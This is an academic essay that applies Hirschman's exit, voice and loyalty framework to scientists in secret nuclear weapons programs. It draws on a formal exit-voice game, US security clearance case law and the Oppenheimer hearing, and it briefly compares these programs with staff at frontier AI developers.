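# Exit, voice and loyalty among scientists in secret state programs and at frontier AI developers

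## Hirschman's theory and what makes a program secret

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert O. Hirschman (1915–2012) set out a theory of how people respond when an organization they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or object and try to change things, which he called voice. Loyalty, an attachment to the organization, affects which of the two they choose. Social scientists have applied the theory to customers, employees, party members and emigrants.

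Hirschman's theory is hard to apply to scientists in secret weapons and space programs. The law forbids them to talk about much of their work, few other employers can use what they know, and many of them believe that their country needs the results. This suggests that either leaving or objecting would require a great sacrifice, and that most will do neither. Employees of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a similar choice in some respects, but contracts and company shares, rather than secrecy law, bind them.

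### How an organization learns that it is failing

Hirschman assumed that every organization lapses sometimes and that many of these lapses can be repaired. He wanted to know what makes the people in charge notice and repair them. Economists answered that competition does, because when customers leave, revenue falls and managers look for the cause. Political scientists studied protest and elections, and paid less attention to people who left. Hirschman thought each discipline understood half of the mechanism.

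Hirschman's observations of a Nigerian railway had led him to doubt the economists' view that competition forces poor performers to improve. In the mid-1960s, while travelling to observe World Bank development projects, he found that the state railway performed poorly even though trucks competed with it for long-distance freight. He came to think that the competition had made the railway worse. The shippers with the most to lose from bad service had moved to trucks, so the railway lost its most persistent critics. Because the government covered the railway's losses, the missing revenue put little pressure on its managers.

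So exit works as a signal only within limits. If nobody leaves, managers get no warning, and if everybody leaves at once, the firm fails before anyone can fix it. Exit is useful when some alert customers leave early and some inert ones stay long enough to pay for the repair. Even then, it can fail if all the competitors share the same fault, because each loses some dissatisfied customers but gains some from its rivals, and no manager sees a drop in numbers.

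Voice is more informative than exit, because people who complain usually say what is wrong, while a departure shows only that something is. But voice takes time and effort, and it may achieve nothing. A successful complaint also helps everyone who kept quiet, so people are tempted to leave the complaining to others. Hirschman may at first have overstated these drawbacks, since his later survey opens with new economic arguments in favor of voice.

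One of Hirschman's own examples is a state school whose teaching has begun to get worse. A parent can move her child to a private school, which is exit, or write to the head or speak at a school board meeting, which is voice. Voice, in Hirschman's usage, runs "all the way from faint grumbling to violent protest". Loyalty is an attachment to the school, perhaps because she went there herself, that keeps a parent from moving her child as soon as a better place comes up. A parent who stays and says nothing may be loyal, but she may also be indifferent, afraid or short of money, so that kind of silence needs separate treatment. For scientists, it also makes sense to extend exit to include refusing to join an organization because of what it does.

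### Three claims

Hirschman's best-known claim is that easy exit can weaken voice. A parent who considers complaining to her child's school weighs an uncertain improvement against moving the child to another school. The better and cheaper the other school, the less reason she has to accept that uncertainty, and the fewer complaints the head receives. Hirschman saw the same effect in politics. Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, and he wrote that the region's generous right of asylum could almost count as a "conspiracy in restraint of voice". Conversely, people with nowhere else to go express their discontent through voice, and Hirschman thought they could have more influence in a political party than the usual theories of elections implied.

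This claim had a personal side for Hirschman, who left Berlin for Paris in April 1933, a little over two months after Hitler came to power. Heins (2020) reads the book through that experience, and quotes a 1974 remark in which Hirschman traced its origin to "a carefully repressed sense of guilt" about the weakened Jewish community that he and other young emigrants had left behind. Hirschman found the guilt intellectually absurd, since by then nobody could have used voice effectively, whether they left or stayed. He was right about the logic, and it limits the claim, because exit reduces an organization's capacity to correct itself only where the people who left could have got a hearing.

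Hirschman also argued that a price rise and a fall in quality drive away different customers. When a firm raises its price, the first to leave are those who barely thought the product worth buying. A fall in quality most hurts the customers who care most about quality, and they would often have paid much more than the firm asked. If a better but more expensive alternative exists, they take it, even though they had been getting more out of the original than anyone else. At the school, the quality-minded parents who can afford the fees move their children to private schools, and they are the ones who could have said exactly where the teaching had failed. The parents who remain notice less or can afford less, and the school settles at its lower level. Hirschman concluded that a tight monopoly could be preferable for goods of this sort, because it keeps the customers who care most about quality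 from leaving.

That argument holds only if a better alternative exists. If the only other option is worse, the people who care most about quality have the most reason to stay. A bomb designer who has come to dislike how his country runs its weapons program may find no better-run program that would take him, and a university post would mean giving up the work. The theory therefore does not imply that the most troubled scientists leave first. Whether they do depends on what troubles them and what else they could do.

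Loyalty leads members to put off leaving, and while they stay, they can improve matters only by speaking up. It can therefore keep the most alert members in place long enough for their objections to do some good. Loyalty also makes a threat to leave more effective, because managers have more to fear from the departure of someone who plainly did not want to go. The threat works only if leaving remains possible, so in Hirschman's account conditions favor voice when exit is open but unattractive. An organization that prevents its members from leaving loses part of the benefit.

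Hirschman developed much of this theory for customers, and the risks are different for employees. Exit is safer than voice for a customer, but an employee is usually safest staying, because leaving means giving up a known salary for an unknown job. Managers also have authority over employees that shops do not have over customers, and a manager may see an objection as disloyalty, which gives a loyal employee a reason to keep quiet. Patriotism in a weapons laboratory could lead scientists to speak up or to keep quiet, and only evidence from the cases can settle which.

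### Where a weapons program fits

Late in the book Hirschman sorted organizations by whether their members react strongly through exit, voice, both or neither. Members of voluntary associations and competing political parties can both resign and argue, and he put some businesses in this group, such as those that sell to a few large buyers. Customers of an ordinary competitive firm can leave but have very little voice. Members of a family, tribe, nation or church have voice but can hardly leave, and Hirschman said the same of the ruling party in a one-party state that is not totalitarian. Members of totalitarian parties, terrorist groups and criminal gangs have neither option, since their leaders treat leaving as treason and objecting as mutiny.

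Hirschman expected organizations that suppress both exit and voice to be less durable than others. Because leaving and speaking up are both so dangerous, members do neither until the organization has declined beyond repair. When they do act, they are more likely to destroy it than to reform it.

The classification has no entry for a weapons laboratory. An American weapons scientist may resign and may argue with his superiors, like a member of a voluntary association, but secrecy limits both freedoms. If he resigns, he cannot describe his work to his next employer. If he wants to object to legislators or the public, who might act on his objection, the law often forbids him to disclose the facts that would support his case. Adelman's *Listen Closely*, an essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary, opens with General James Mattis, who resigned as US defense secretary after profound disagreements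 with President Trump over foreign policy. Mattis explained the disagreement in a letter that reached the press the same day. This was a public exit, which combines leaving with voice. A scientist whose reasons lie in classified documents can often manage only a quiet exit, leaving without making his reasons public.

This puts a secret weapons program near the totalitarian party and the gang, where exit and voice are both weak, but it differs from them in two ways. In the American case at least, a scientist who resigned and kept the secrets committed no offense. Program leaders also need technical criticism, because a bomb or a rocket fails if nobody dares to point out an error in the calculations. They therefore have reason to invite such criticism even while they discourage questions about whether to build the weapon at all. A totalitarian party has no comparable need for members who contradict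 it. Hirschman's table does not distinguish technical objections from objections to a program's purpose, but any count of "voice" in a laboratory will mislead unless it separates them.

Hirschman also considered whether management feels the effects of its members' responses, which matters for weapons programs. The Nigerian railway lost customers but carried on because the treasury paid. A weapons program is also publicly funded, so one physicist's departure does not reduce its income and harms the program only if he is hard to replace.

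### The features of a secret state program

For this theory, a secret state program has five features. The work is classified, which means the state restricts by law who may know about it. Staff need a security clearance, a revocable permission to see classified information, and often cannot hold the job without one. Managers compartmentalize information, giving each worker only what their task requires. Only one or a few employers hire people with the relevant skills. Finally, disclosing classified information is a crime.

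Classification and criminal penalties mainly restrict public voice. The small number of employers makes exit harder by increasing career dependence, which is how much less a person's skills, record and income would be worth elsewhere. Clearance affects both voice and exit, because an official can end a career by withdrawing it, without proving misconduct in court. After the war, the FBI's concerns about Hirschman's membership of a socialist youth movement in Berlin hampered his own search for government intelligence work. In 1951 he lost a post in Paris because of a security review and went to Colombia as an economic adviser instead.

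Compartmentalization, the least obvious of the five, keeps a worker from knowing enough to object with confidence. It also hinders what political scientists call horizontal voice, the talk among members about a shared grievance that usually comes before anyone approaches the people in charge. A chemist with doubts about the product may not know what the product is, and may have no permitted way to find out whether the engineers in the next building share them.

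The American and Soviet nuclear weapons programs had all five features, in different strengths.

| Feature | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Classified work | The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made data on nuclear weapons secret by default, but press and Congress could debate weapons policy | Secrecy extended to the names of leading designers and to whole towns, which public maps left out |
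| Clearance | A civilian agency granted it, and by the 1950s a scientist could contest its loss before a hearing board | The security police vetted staff, and a scientist had no independent body to appeal to |
| Compartmentalization | The army imposed it on the wartime Manhattan Project, with more open discussion among the scientists inside Los Alamos | A "first department" in each institute controlled access to secret papers |
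| Employers | Los Alamos and, from 1952, Livermore designed the bombs; universities and private firms offered other work | Arzamas-16 and, from 1955, a second center in the Urals designed the bombs; the state was the employer everywhere else too |
| Criminal penalties | Disclosure could bring prison and in extreme cases death; resignation was lawful | Disclosure was a crime, flight abroad counted as treason, and from 1940 to 1956 so-called unauthorized quitting of any job was an offense |

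In every row of the table, the Soviet program is closer than the American one to the organizations in which Hirschman saw neither exit nor voice. The widest gap is probably in exit. An American physicist could leave for a university that had no ties to the weapons program, while a Soviet physicist could at best move to another state institute, where the same authorities held his file. If scientists stay silent because leaving and objecting are hard or risky, Soviet scientists should have done both less often than American ones, at least over comparable grievances. The comparison is rough because the two groups also differed in what they believed about their governments and in what they had to fear outside work.

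### East Germany and the thesis to be tested

After the events of 1989, Hirschman revised the claim that exit weakens voice. East Germany had fitted the claim well for most of its forty years, because many people who might have led an opposition went west or were pushed out by the authorities. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and East Germans left through it in large numbers while crowds protested in the major East German cities. In *Exit, voice and the fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) argued that emigration and protest had together brought down the regime, although people had until then experienced the two mainly as alternatives.

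The departures helped cause the protests. People who wanted to stay saw their neighbors and colleagues leave, took it as a sign that things could not continue, and went out to demand change. Exit still removed potential protesters, as Hirschman argued in 1970, but it also alarmed and informed those who remained, and in 1989 the second effect was stronger. In *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, Pfaff (2006) used the case to develop a theory of how exit and voice together affect collective action.

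The word "saw" is important for secret programs because exit can set off voice only if the people who stay learn that someone has left and have some idea why. Secrecy interferes with both. A physicist who leaves a closed laboratory may tell his division that he wants to teach, and a colleague in another compartment may never hear that he has gone. The seesaw is another reason to expect little from exit here, since each quiet departure also removes someone who might have objected. Hirschman described this loss in 1970 and found in 1993 that exit can compensate for it by setting off voice, but a secret program can suffer the loss without that compensation.

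Together, these points suggest a thesis to test against the historical cases. Clearance and criminal law made voice risky. Career dependence made exit difficult, and secrecy meant that outsiders could learn little from a scientist's departure. Patriotism, which on Hirschman's account might have turned reluctant leavers into critics, made both exit and voice feel like betrayal. As a result, most scientists who disagreed with what their program was doing stayed and did not object.

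The thesis extends Hirschman's theory to a setting that his classification leaves out, but there are serious alternative explanations for the scientists' silence. They may have approved of the work, or found the physics absorbing and seldom thought about its use. Compartmentalization may have left some of them without enough knowledge to disagree. In all of these cases, the scientists had no objections to suppress, so having less to lose by speaking or leaving would have changed little. The thesis would be stronger if diaries, private letters or conversations with trusted colleagues showed that scientists held objections at the time, and if they spoke or left more often when they had less to lose. Cases of people who spoke anyway and bore the full consequences count against its strongest form.

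Outward calm is poor evidence for any of these explanations. East Germany looked stable until 1989, and as Pfaff recounts, its collapse surprised many specialists who studied it.

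## Silence and a model of when people choose it

Hirschman wrote as if a dissatisfied member makes a single decision, whether to leave or to speak up. *Review Article*, by the political philosopher Brian Barry (1974), set out to criticize the internal logic of Hirschman's book in detail. According to Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously*, Barry objected that members make two separate decisions, whether to leave or stay and whether to object or keep quiet, which gives four combinations.

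| | Objects | Does not object |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | Resigns in protest, as Mattis did | Takes another job and gives no reason |
| Stays | Argues from inside | Carries on and says nothing |

A scientist who argues with his director for a year and then leaves without saying anything publicly counts as a protester in this table, because he did object. Outsiders see only a quiet exit, so anyone who measures dissent by public resignations will miss him.

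The most important cell in the table is the last, which Barry called "silent non-exit". A state that stops its physicists from leaving may see no reaction, because they can stay and say nothing. If leaving and objecting were their only options, the state would hear more complaints. Hirschman discussed members who stay and wait, but he explained their behavior by loyalty, which Barry dismissed as an "ad hoc equation-filler" that could account for almost any outcome. In *The Great Wall of Silence*, a study of authoritarian regimes, Brito Vieira (2020) argued that silence belongs beside exit and voice as a core concept.

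The psychologist Caryl Rusbult, who had earlier studied unhappy couples, and the management scholar Dan Farrell distinguished between two groups of employees who stay and say nothing. Loyal employees wait quietly in the hope that things will improve. Others show a response that Rusbult and Farrell added and called neglect, in which they keep the job but make less effort, lose interest and think worse of the place. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, treat neglect as a form of exit, since the person has accepted the change and adjusted to it. In a weapons laboratory, a neglectful physicist might put their energy into unclassified research while keeping their post, so the staff list would not distinguish them from a contented colleague.

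### Silence in ordinary workplaces

Employees often keep quiet even where nothing is secret. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from a range of industries, and 85 percent recalled feeling unable to raise a concern at work. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken call the wider pattern organizational silence. They explain in NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* that employees tend to expect trouble if they speak up and doubt that it would make a difference. The article also cites a survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly.

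Forty interviews are too few to establish a reliable rate, and holding back one concern is very different from years of silence about a weapon. But the finding does provide a baseline. If employees with no clearance to lose keep quiet about ordinary problems, silence in a weapons laboratory is not enough to show that secrecy caused it. Supporting the thesis requires evidence that scientists in secret programs kept quiet more often, or about more serious problems, than they would have elsewhere.

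People who keep quiet because they are afraid may behave differently from people who think speaking is pointless. In *The Bridge Connecting Science and Practice*, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology cites some evidence that apathy is a more common reason for silence than fear, and that employees who doubt they can change anything may leave. A theory of silence should therefore separate the harm a person risks by speaking from the chance that anyone will act on what they say.

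### The game

Decades of work with Hirschman's terms had not produced a theory that did this. In *Exit, voice and loyalty*, Dowding, John and colleagues reviewed the research and found the results somewhat disappointing, given how perceptive the original idea was. They thought the scheme was more complex than it looked. Clark and colleagues blamed some of the confusion on the lack of a formal model, and they built one as a game between a citizen and a government.

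A scientist and a laboratory director can fill those two roles, although Clark and colleagues do not use this example. Suppose a director has moved a physicist's group from reactor research to warhead design against the physicist's wishes. The physicist has lost something he valued, and the director has gained something. The game gives this disputed benefit a value of 1 for both of them and measures everything else against it.

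The physicist moves first. He can leave, object, or stay and say nothing. If he objects, the director either gives way or refuses, and after a refusal the physicist decides whether to leave or stay. Three quantities determine what each of them will do:

- *E* is the value to the physicist of leaving, compared with staying and putting up with the change, which counts as 0.
- *c* is what it costs him to object, and it is always more than 0.
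- *L* is the value to the director of keeping him, also more than 0.

| How it ends | Physicist gets | Director gets |
|---|---|---|
| Physicist leaves without objecting | E | 1 |
| Physicist stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + L |
| Physicist objects, director gives way | 1 − c | L |
| Physicist objects, director refuses, physicist leaves | E − c | 1 |
| Physicist objects, director refuses, physicist stays | −c | 1 + L |

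Clark and colleagues call the second outcome "loyalty", by which they mean that the person stays and accepts the loss. The term doesn't imply that the person feels loyal, so "silence" is clearer.

*E* compares leaving with staying, so it includes more than salary. A physicist's conscience raises *E* if he hates warhead work, because he gains more by leaving, and his patriotism lowers *E* if leaving would make him feel like a deserter.

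The solution starts from the last decision and works back. After a refusal, the physicist has already suffered the harm from objecting, whether he leaves or stays, so he leaves if *E* is above 0 and otherwise stays. The director can foresee this. If he expects the physicist to stay, he gets 1 + *L* by refusing and only *L* by giving way, so he refuses. If he expects the physicist to leave, he gets 1 by refusing, so he gives way only if *L* is greater than 1, meaning he would rather lose the disputed benefit than the physicist.

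The physicist can foresee this before he speaks. He objects only if he expects the director to give way and 1 − *c*, his gain from a successful objection, is at least as large as *E*. Otherwise he leaves if *E* is positive and stays silent if it is not.

### Four invented cases

The numbers below are made up to show how the game works. In the first case, *E* is 0.3, *c* is 0.2 and *L* is 1.5. If the director refused, the physicist would get 0.1 by leaving and −0.2 by staying, so he would leave. That would leave the director with 1, while giving way gets him 1.5, so he gives way. The physicist therefore gets 0.8 by objecting and 0.3 by leaving at once, so he objects. Each of the other cases changes one number.

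| Case | E | c | L | Value of objecting | Value of leaving at once | Value of silence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | He objects and the director gives way |
| Objecting costs more | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | He leaves without objecting |
| Leaving is worse than staying | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | He stays and says nothing |
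| The director can easily replace him | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | He leaves without objecting |

When the penalty for objecting rises, the physicist leaves quietly. The director would still have given way, but winning the argument is no longer worth the penalty. The thesis about secret programs treated the penalty for objecting and the difficulty of leaving as one thing, but in this model they have different effects. Rules that only make it dangerous to speak should drive objectors out of a laboratory. Objectors will stay and keep silent only if leaving is worse than staying.

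In the case closest to the thesis, the physicist would be worse off leaving than staying. The director needs him as much as before, and objecting still lowers his payoff by only 0.2. But the director knows that the physicist would stay after a refusal, so the director gets 2.5 by refusing and 1.5 by giving way. The physicist would lose the 0.2 and gain nothing. Making that loss smaller would not help him, because at any loss above 0 silence is still better than a complaint that the director will ignore. If this is right, a protected complaints channel does little for people who would be worse off leaving.

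People who lose the option to leave therefore also lose the threat that made others listen. Clark and colleagues think Hirschman had the causation backwards when he wrote that people often decide whether to leave based on what voice might achieve. In their game, voice works only because the speaker might leave. They also reject his later view that voice is, or should be, most important where leaving is impossible or very hard, because in their game objecting achieves nothing in those cases.

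But being able to leave is not enough, as the replaceable physicist shows. How replaceable a scientist is also depends on what he is asking for, because the game measures *L* against the disputed benefit. A director might restore a good designer's research budget to keep him and still refuse to cancel a warhead for his sake. His *L* is then above 1 in the dispute over money and far below 1 in the dispute over the weapon. This may be a large part of why scientists with influence inside a program have so little influence over its purpose.

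### What silence can and cannot show

The game gives a reason not to infer consent from silence. The physicist who has no acceptable way to leave disagrees as much as the one who objects, but he says nothing because he expects an objection to fail. His silence also does not show that the director could manage without him. Clark and colleagues make this point about East Germany, where the government's concessions to protesters in 1989 showed that it had depended on its people all along.

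Powerful people may be silent too. Clark and colleagues extend the game by letting the government first decide whether to take the benefit. A government that depends on a citizen who can leave does not take it, because it would then have to return the benefit or lose the citizen. In the starting case, a director who thought ahead would never have moved the physicist's group. Nobody would have seen the physicist object, although the physicist had more influence than anyone else in the table.

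So silence can come from satisfaction, weakness or strength, and a historian cannot tell which from an archive with no letters of protest. It helps to know what a scientist wanted and what he could have done next.

### What the game leaves out

The game treats the dispute as a fight over a fixed prize. The director knows what he has taken, so nothing the physicist tells him can change his mind. This fits an objection to building the bomb better than a technical objection, which the director wants to hear and the physicist can raise without a threat. But the game assumes too much even about a dispute over the bomb itself, because both men may be unsure whether the weapon will make the country safer, and a good argument could change what the director wants. Schoppa criticizes the game for leaving out this use of voice, which gives the people in charge information that helps them see their own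 interests differently.

The basic game also assumes that each player knows the other's position exactly. Clark and colleagues relax this assumption and find that uncertainty can help people who have nowhere else to go, because a government that cannot tell who is able to leave may listen to them. Such people therefore have reason to hide that they cannot leave. This is harder for a scientist in a secret program, whose employer often knows who else could hire him and may have a say in whether they do. Uncertainty also explains why someone might object, be ignored and then leave, which cannot happen in the basic game. That person overestimated how much the organization needed him.

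The model also leaves out colleagues. Clark et al. assume that any group has already solved the problem of acting together, and Schoppa replies that this omits the heart of politics. Suppose each of five physicists is worth 0.3 to the director. He can let any one of them go, but losing all five would mean losing 1.5, so together they could make him give way. They would first have to find out that they agree, and each might wait for the others to act. Hirschman (1974) warned that what looks like apathy is often considerable interest combined with the hope that someone else will make the effort.

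Schoppa argues that people with no way out are the most likely to overcome this problem. A sudden shock that nobody can escape gives them all a reason to act, and people who stay put for years form ties they can use to recruit one another. He therefore expects organizations to respond when leaving is very easy and again when it is nearly impossible. In between, leaving is too hard to be a good threat but not hard enough to drive people together, so most of them do nothing. Schoppa derived his curves by reasoning and asks for studies to test them. He expects collective protest when nobody can leave, whereas the game predicts silence.

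Some evidence supports Schoppa's side. Hirschman's 1974 article reports a survey by Orbell and Uno in Columbus, Ohio, which asked residents how they planned to deal with problems in their neighborhoods. Segregation limited where Black residents could move, and they were more likely to plan political action than white residents of similar status in similar areas. Hirschman also thought that the Soviet Union after Stalin, which kept its borders closed but limited repression, got more open dissent than its leaders had planned for. The survey recorded intentions and the Soviet example is a broad impression, but both suggest that people who cannot leave will not necessarily stay silent if they can talk to one another. Compartmentalization makes such talk difficult, so a secret program may have the captive members that Schoppa's argument requires but not the conversations between them.

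Hirschman also questioned whether people always lose something by speaking. He saw in the protests that followed the American invasion of Cambodia and the shooting of students at Kent State University in 1970 that people sometimes find voice fulfilling in itself. He expected this mostly where the public interest is at stake, so customers would leave if a firm's food tasted bad but complain if it was a health hazard. A weapon is plainly a matter of public interest. If the trapped physicist gained 0.1 from objecting itself, he would object even though he knew the director would refuse. The game can include such people only by dropping its assumption that *c* is above 0, and then it doesn't explain why some scientists feel this way and most do not.

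The physicist in the game can complain only to his director. Clark and colleagues leave out the damage that voice does to a government because they take it to be the same whether or not the government gives way. This is reasonable for a protest that has already happened, but a scientist may threaten to go to the press if the director refuses and stay quiet if he gives way. Suppose the embarrassment would lower the director's payoff by 1.2. He would then get 1.3 from refusing and 1.5 from giving way, so the threat of publicity would make him give way even though the physicist cannot leave. The threat works only if the director believes it, and he has good reason to doubt it where disclosure is a crime.

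Finally, leaving ends the matter in the game, but often not in reality. A physicist who resigns still lives in a world with the bomb he helped to design. Hirschman made a similar point about schools in 1970, observing that a parent who moves her child to a private school still lives among the people the state school educates. An employer may also be able to harm someone who has left. Suppose the director in the starting case can do damage worth 0.5 to anyone who objects first and then resigns. After a refusal, the physicist would now get −0.4 by leaving and −0.2 by staying, so he would stay. The director can therefore refuse without losing him, and the physicist, expecting this, leaves quietly at the outset for his 0.3. Objecting is no harder than before and the outside job is just as good, but he can no longer credibly threaten to resign if refused. Because he never objects, the director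 never has to punish him, so fear of reprisals may explain much of the silence even in a program with very few on record.

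## How security clearance raises the cost of speaking and leaving

Security clearance lets an American weapons program harm people after they resign, so threatening to resign gives them little leverage. A bomb designer who quits after an argument will probably look for work at another weapons laboratory or a defense contractor. Most of those jobs also require a clearance, so an official who withdraws the designer's clearance takes away the jobs that made resigning bearable.

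How much the designer would lose with his clearance depends on where else he could work. A physicist with an offer from a university that does no secret work can lose his clearance and keep the offer, but a warhead specialist who cannot publish or describe his twenty years of work may never get such an offer. If this reasoning is right, the fear of losing a clearance should silence specialists more than newcomers, and people who hope to stay in the field more than those ready to leave it.

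### How an official can close a field of work

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nobody may see secret nuclear weapons data until investigators have reported on his character, associations and loyalty and the agency has decided that giving him access would not endanger the country. A weapons designer who loses his clearance can no longer do his job, and may have trouble finding work elsewhere. In *The Censorship Machine*, the former CIA analyst Curlee (2026) recalls the astronomer Frank Kameny, whom the Army Map Service dismissed in 1957 during a purge of gay employees. The government barred him from federal service and from the defense industry, which employed astronomers. Kameny had not objected to any program, but a dissenter who lost his clearance would have been shut out of the same jobs.

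Courts at first gave some help to people who lost their clearances. William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, lost his over alleged communist associations. His employer, a Navy contractor, let him go, and he could not find other work in aeronautics. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled for him because neither Congress nor the president had explicitly authorized a procedure that kept him from confronting his accusers. The Court left open whether such a procedure would be lawful if they did authorize it.

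The leading case since then is the Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a laborer at a base in Washington State that serviced Trident submarines, which carry nuclear weapons. The Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record, part of which he had left off his application, and his past drinking problems. Every job at the base was sensitive, so the Navy could not reassign him there and dismissed him.

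A federal employee can normally appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent tribunal, where the agency has to show that the evidence favors its decision. The Court held, by five votes to three, that the board could check whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had in fact refused one, whether it had followed the procedures and whether a transfer was feasible. The board could not review whether the refusal was justified. Officials grant clearance only when it is "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", so the majority accepted that doubtful cases should go against the employee. It also stressed that a refusal is not a judgment of a person's character, since an official may be worried only about relatives in a hostile country. Justice White objected in dissent that an employee could now lose his job over false allegations,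 or for reasons unconnected with security, without a right to a hearing on them.

The Navy did give Egan notice of its reasons, a chance to reply and an internal appeal. He was not a dissenter, so his case is not evidence that agencies use clearances to punish objections. The case matters here because a scientist who believes his agency did punish him must prove a hidden motive, and the tribunal that hears his appeal is not allowed to examine the stated reasons.

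The ruling's reach is still disputed. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, points out that the case began as a narrow question about what Congress intended in a statute, but executive officials have since cited it to support broad presidential powers. In *Dorfmont v. Brown*, a woman who had lost her clearance claimed that the government had denied her due process, and the trial court dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction. In 2013, the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* described the question of whether courts can review constitutional claims as a recurring source of confusion. A scientist deciding whether to object has to plan for the possibility that no judge will review his case.

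### What an objector may know and say

Even a cleared scientist sees only what his own task requires, which weakens any objection he might raise. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, part of a guide for people who classify documents at the US Department of Energy, describes how easily officials can claim inside knowledge, refuse to share it and insist that anyone who had it would agree with them. An engineer who doubts the need for a new warhead may hear this from her director. She cannot check the claim, and the director may sincerely believe it.

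Compartmentalization can also hide technical mistakes. In 1912–13, British navy officials secretly compared two systems for aiming ships' guns and chose the worse one because of the secrecy, according to the same guide. That choice hurt the navy at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

On most subjects, information becomes classified when an official decides that it should. The Atomic Energy Act instead applies the label "restricted data" to all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the material for them, and the use of that material to produce energy. The data remain restricted until the government declassifies them. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the rule covers a new idea about a warhead from the moment someone has it.

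In 1979 the government used this rule against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article by Howard Morland as an attack on nuclear secrecy. Morland, a freelance writer who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses, had worked out a rough design for the hydrogen bomb from interviews, plant visits and published material. A federal court stopped publication for about half a year. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) calls this the longest such restraint in American history.

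DeVolpi and his three coauthors had read Morland's draft before the case began. Because they had no access to secrets about hydrogen bombs, they were free to comment on it but could not tell how closely his diagrams matched a real weapon. Two of them later needed clearances to help the magazine's defense. Weapons designers know whether a public claim about a weapon is right, but they can't say so and have to leave the public argument to people who are partly guessing.

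The experience of the four is also evidence that scientists with clearances were not always intimidated into silence. They worked at Argonne National Laboratory, which the Department of Energy funds, and publicly criticized the department's conduct. They reported some signs of disappointment but no pressure to stop. Argonne does not design weapons, so they probably had less to lose than staff at Los Alamos, but their clearances did not depend on agreeing with the department.

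Resigning does not end the duty of secrecy. When Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968, he promised to submit anything he wrote about the agency for review before publication, both during and after his employment. He worked for the agency in South Vietnam, left in 1976, and then published a critical book, *Decent Interval*, without submitting it. The government sued him, though it conceded for the purposes of the lawsuit that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a majority of the Supreme Court still ordered him to hand over his profits. He had already received about $60,000 in advances.

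The majority reasoned that a former officer cannot judge alone what might expose a source. The CIA's director had testified that foreign sources had stopped working with the agency because of books like Snepp's. The majority also suggested that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions even without a signed agreement. Three justices dissented, calling the penalty drastic and pointing out that the book had disclosed none of the secrets Snepp's agreement was meant to protect.

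This kind of review allows criticism. Curlee's own attack on the government passed CIA review, and if the agency and the author disagree about a passage, the agency must ask a court to stop publication. But the author has to wait, and the former employer sees the criticism first. Someone who resigns over a secret program and wants to say why must therefore show the explanation to the people it criticizes and negotiate with them before making it public. In May 2026, according to Curlee, the administration proposed a secrecy agreement for the whole federal workforce that would also cover unclassified "pre-decisional or deliberative material", which would include much of the internal argument over whether to build a weapon.

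### The Oppenheimer hearing

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos during World War II and later chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. In 1949 the committee advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman ordered one a few months later. By the end of 1953 Oppenheimer was only a consultant, with a contract due to expire the following June.

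In December 1953 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Lewis Strauss, told Oppenheimer that his clearance was in question and raised the possibility of his resigning as a consultant, which would avoid a formal review of the charges. Oppenheimer refused, because resigning would have meant accepting that he was unfit to serve. The general manager, Kenneth Nichols, set out the charges in a letter dated December 23. Most concerned Oppenheimer's communist friends, relatives and donations before and during the war, and his conflicting stories about a friend's 1943 approach on behalf of the Soviets, while the rest concerned the hydrogen bomb.

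Nichols objected to Oppenheimer's later conduct as well as his original advice. *The Oppenheimer Case*, a 1954 essay, recounts Nichols's allegation that Oppenheimer stopped voicing opposition after Truman's decision but then supported the project with so little enthusiasm that he slowed it down. Oppenheimer had offered to resign as chairman of the advisers because he had disapproved of the program they were now working on. On this charge, an adviser who had lost an argument could get into trouble without saying anything more against the policy, so silence was less safe for him than the thesis about secret programs assumes.

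A three-man board under Gordon Gray heard about forty witnesses in April and May 1954. It found Oppenheimer loyal and credited him with "an unusual ability to keep to himself vital secrets", but recommended two to one against restoring his clearance. Time's *The Atom* quotes the majority's concern that he "may have departed his role as scientific adviser". They feared he had been highly persuasive on matters where his convictions did not necessarily reflect technical judgment or protect the country's strongest offensive military interests. In this passage, the majority treated advice about a weapon's purpose, unlike technical advice, as outside an adviser's proper role and a possible reason for distrust.

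The case then went to the five commissioners. The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) refused Oppenheimer's lawyers an oral argument but accepted a written brief. Five days after they filed it, Nichols, who had brought the charges, sent in his own recommendation against Oppenheimer. The Federation of American Scientists (1954) reported that the chairman of Congress's joint committee on atomic energy would leave the matter alone if the commissioners upheld the board, but might hold hearings if they cleared Oppenheimer. On June 29 the commissioners voted four to one against him.

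| Who decided | Vote | View of the hydrogen bomb charges |
|---|---|---|
| Gray and Morgan, board majority | Against clearance | His influence as an adviser and his conduct toward the project troubled them |
| Evans, board minority | For clearance | He did not hinder the bomb |
| Strauss, Zuckert and Campbell, commissioners | Against clearance | He was entitled to his opinion; they relied on his character and associations |
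| Murray, commissioner | Against clearance | Sincere moral opposition need not make a man a security risk |
| Smyth, commissioner | For clearance | These were the most important charges, and the evidence did not support them |

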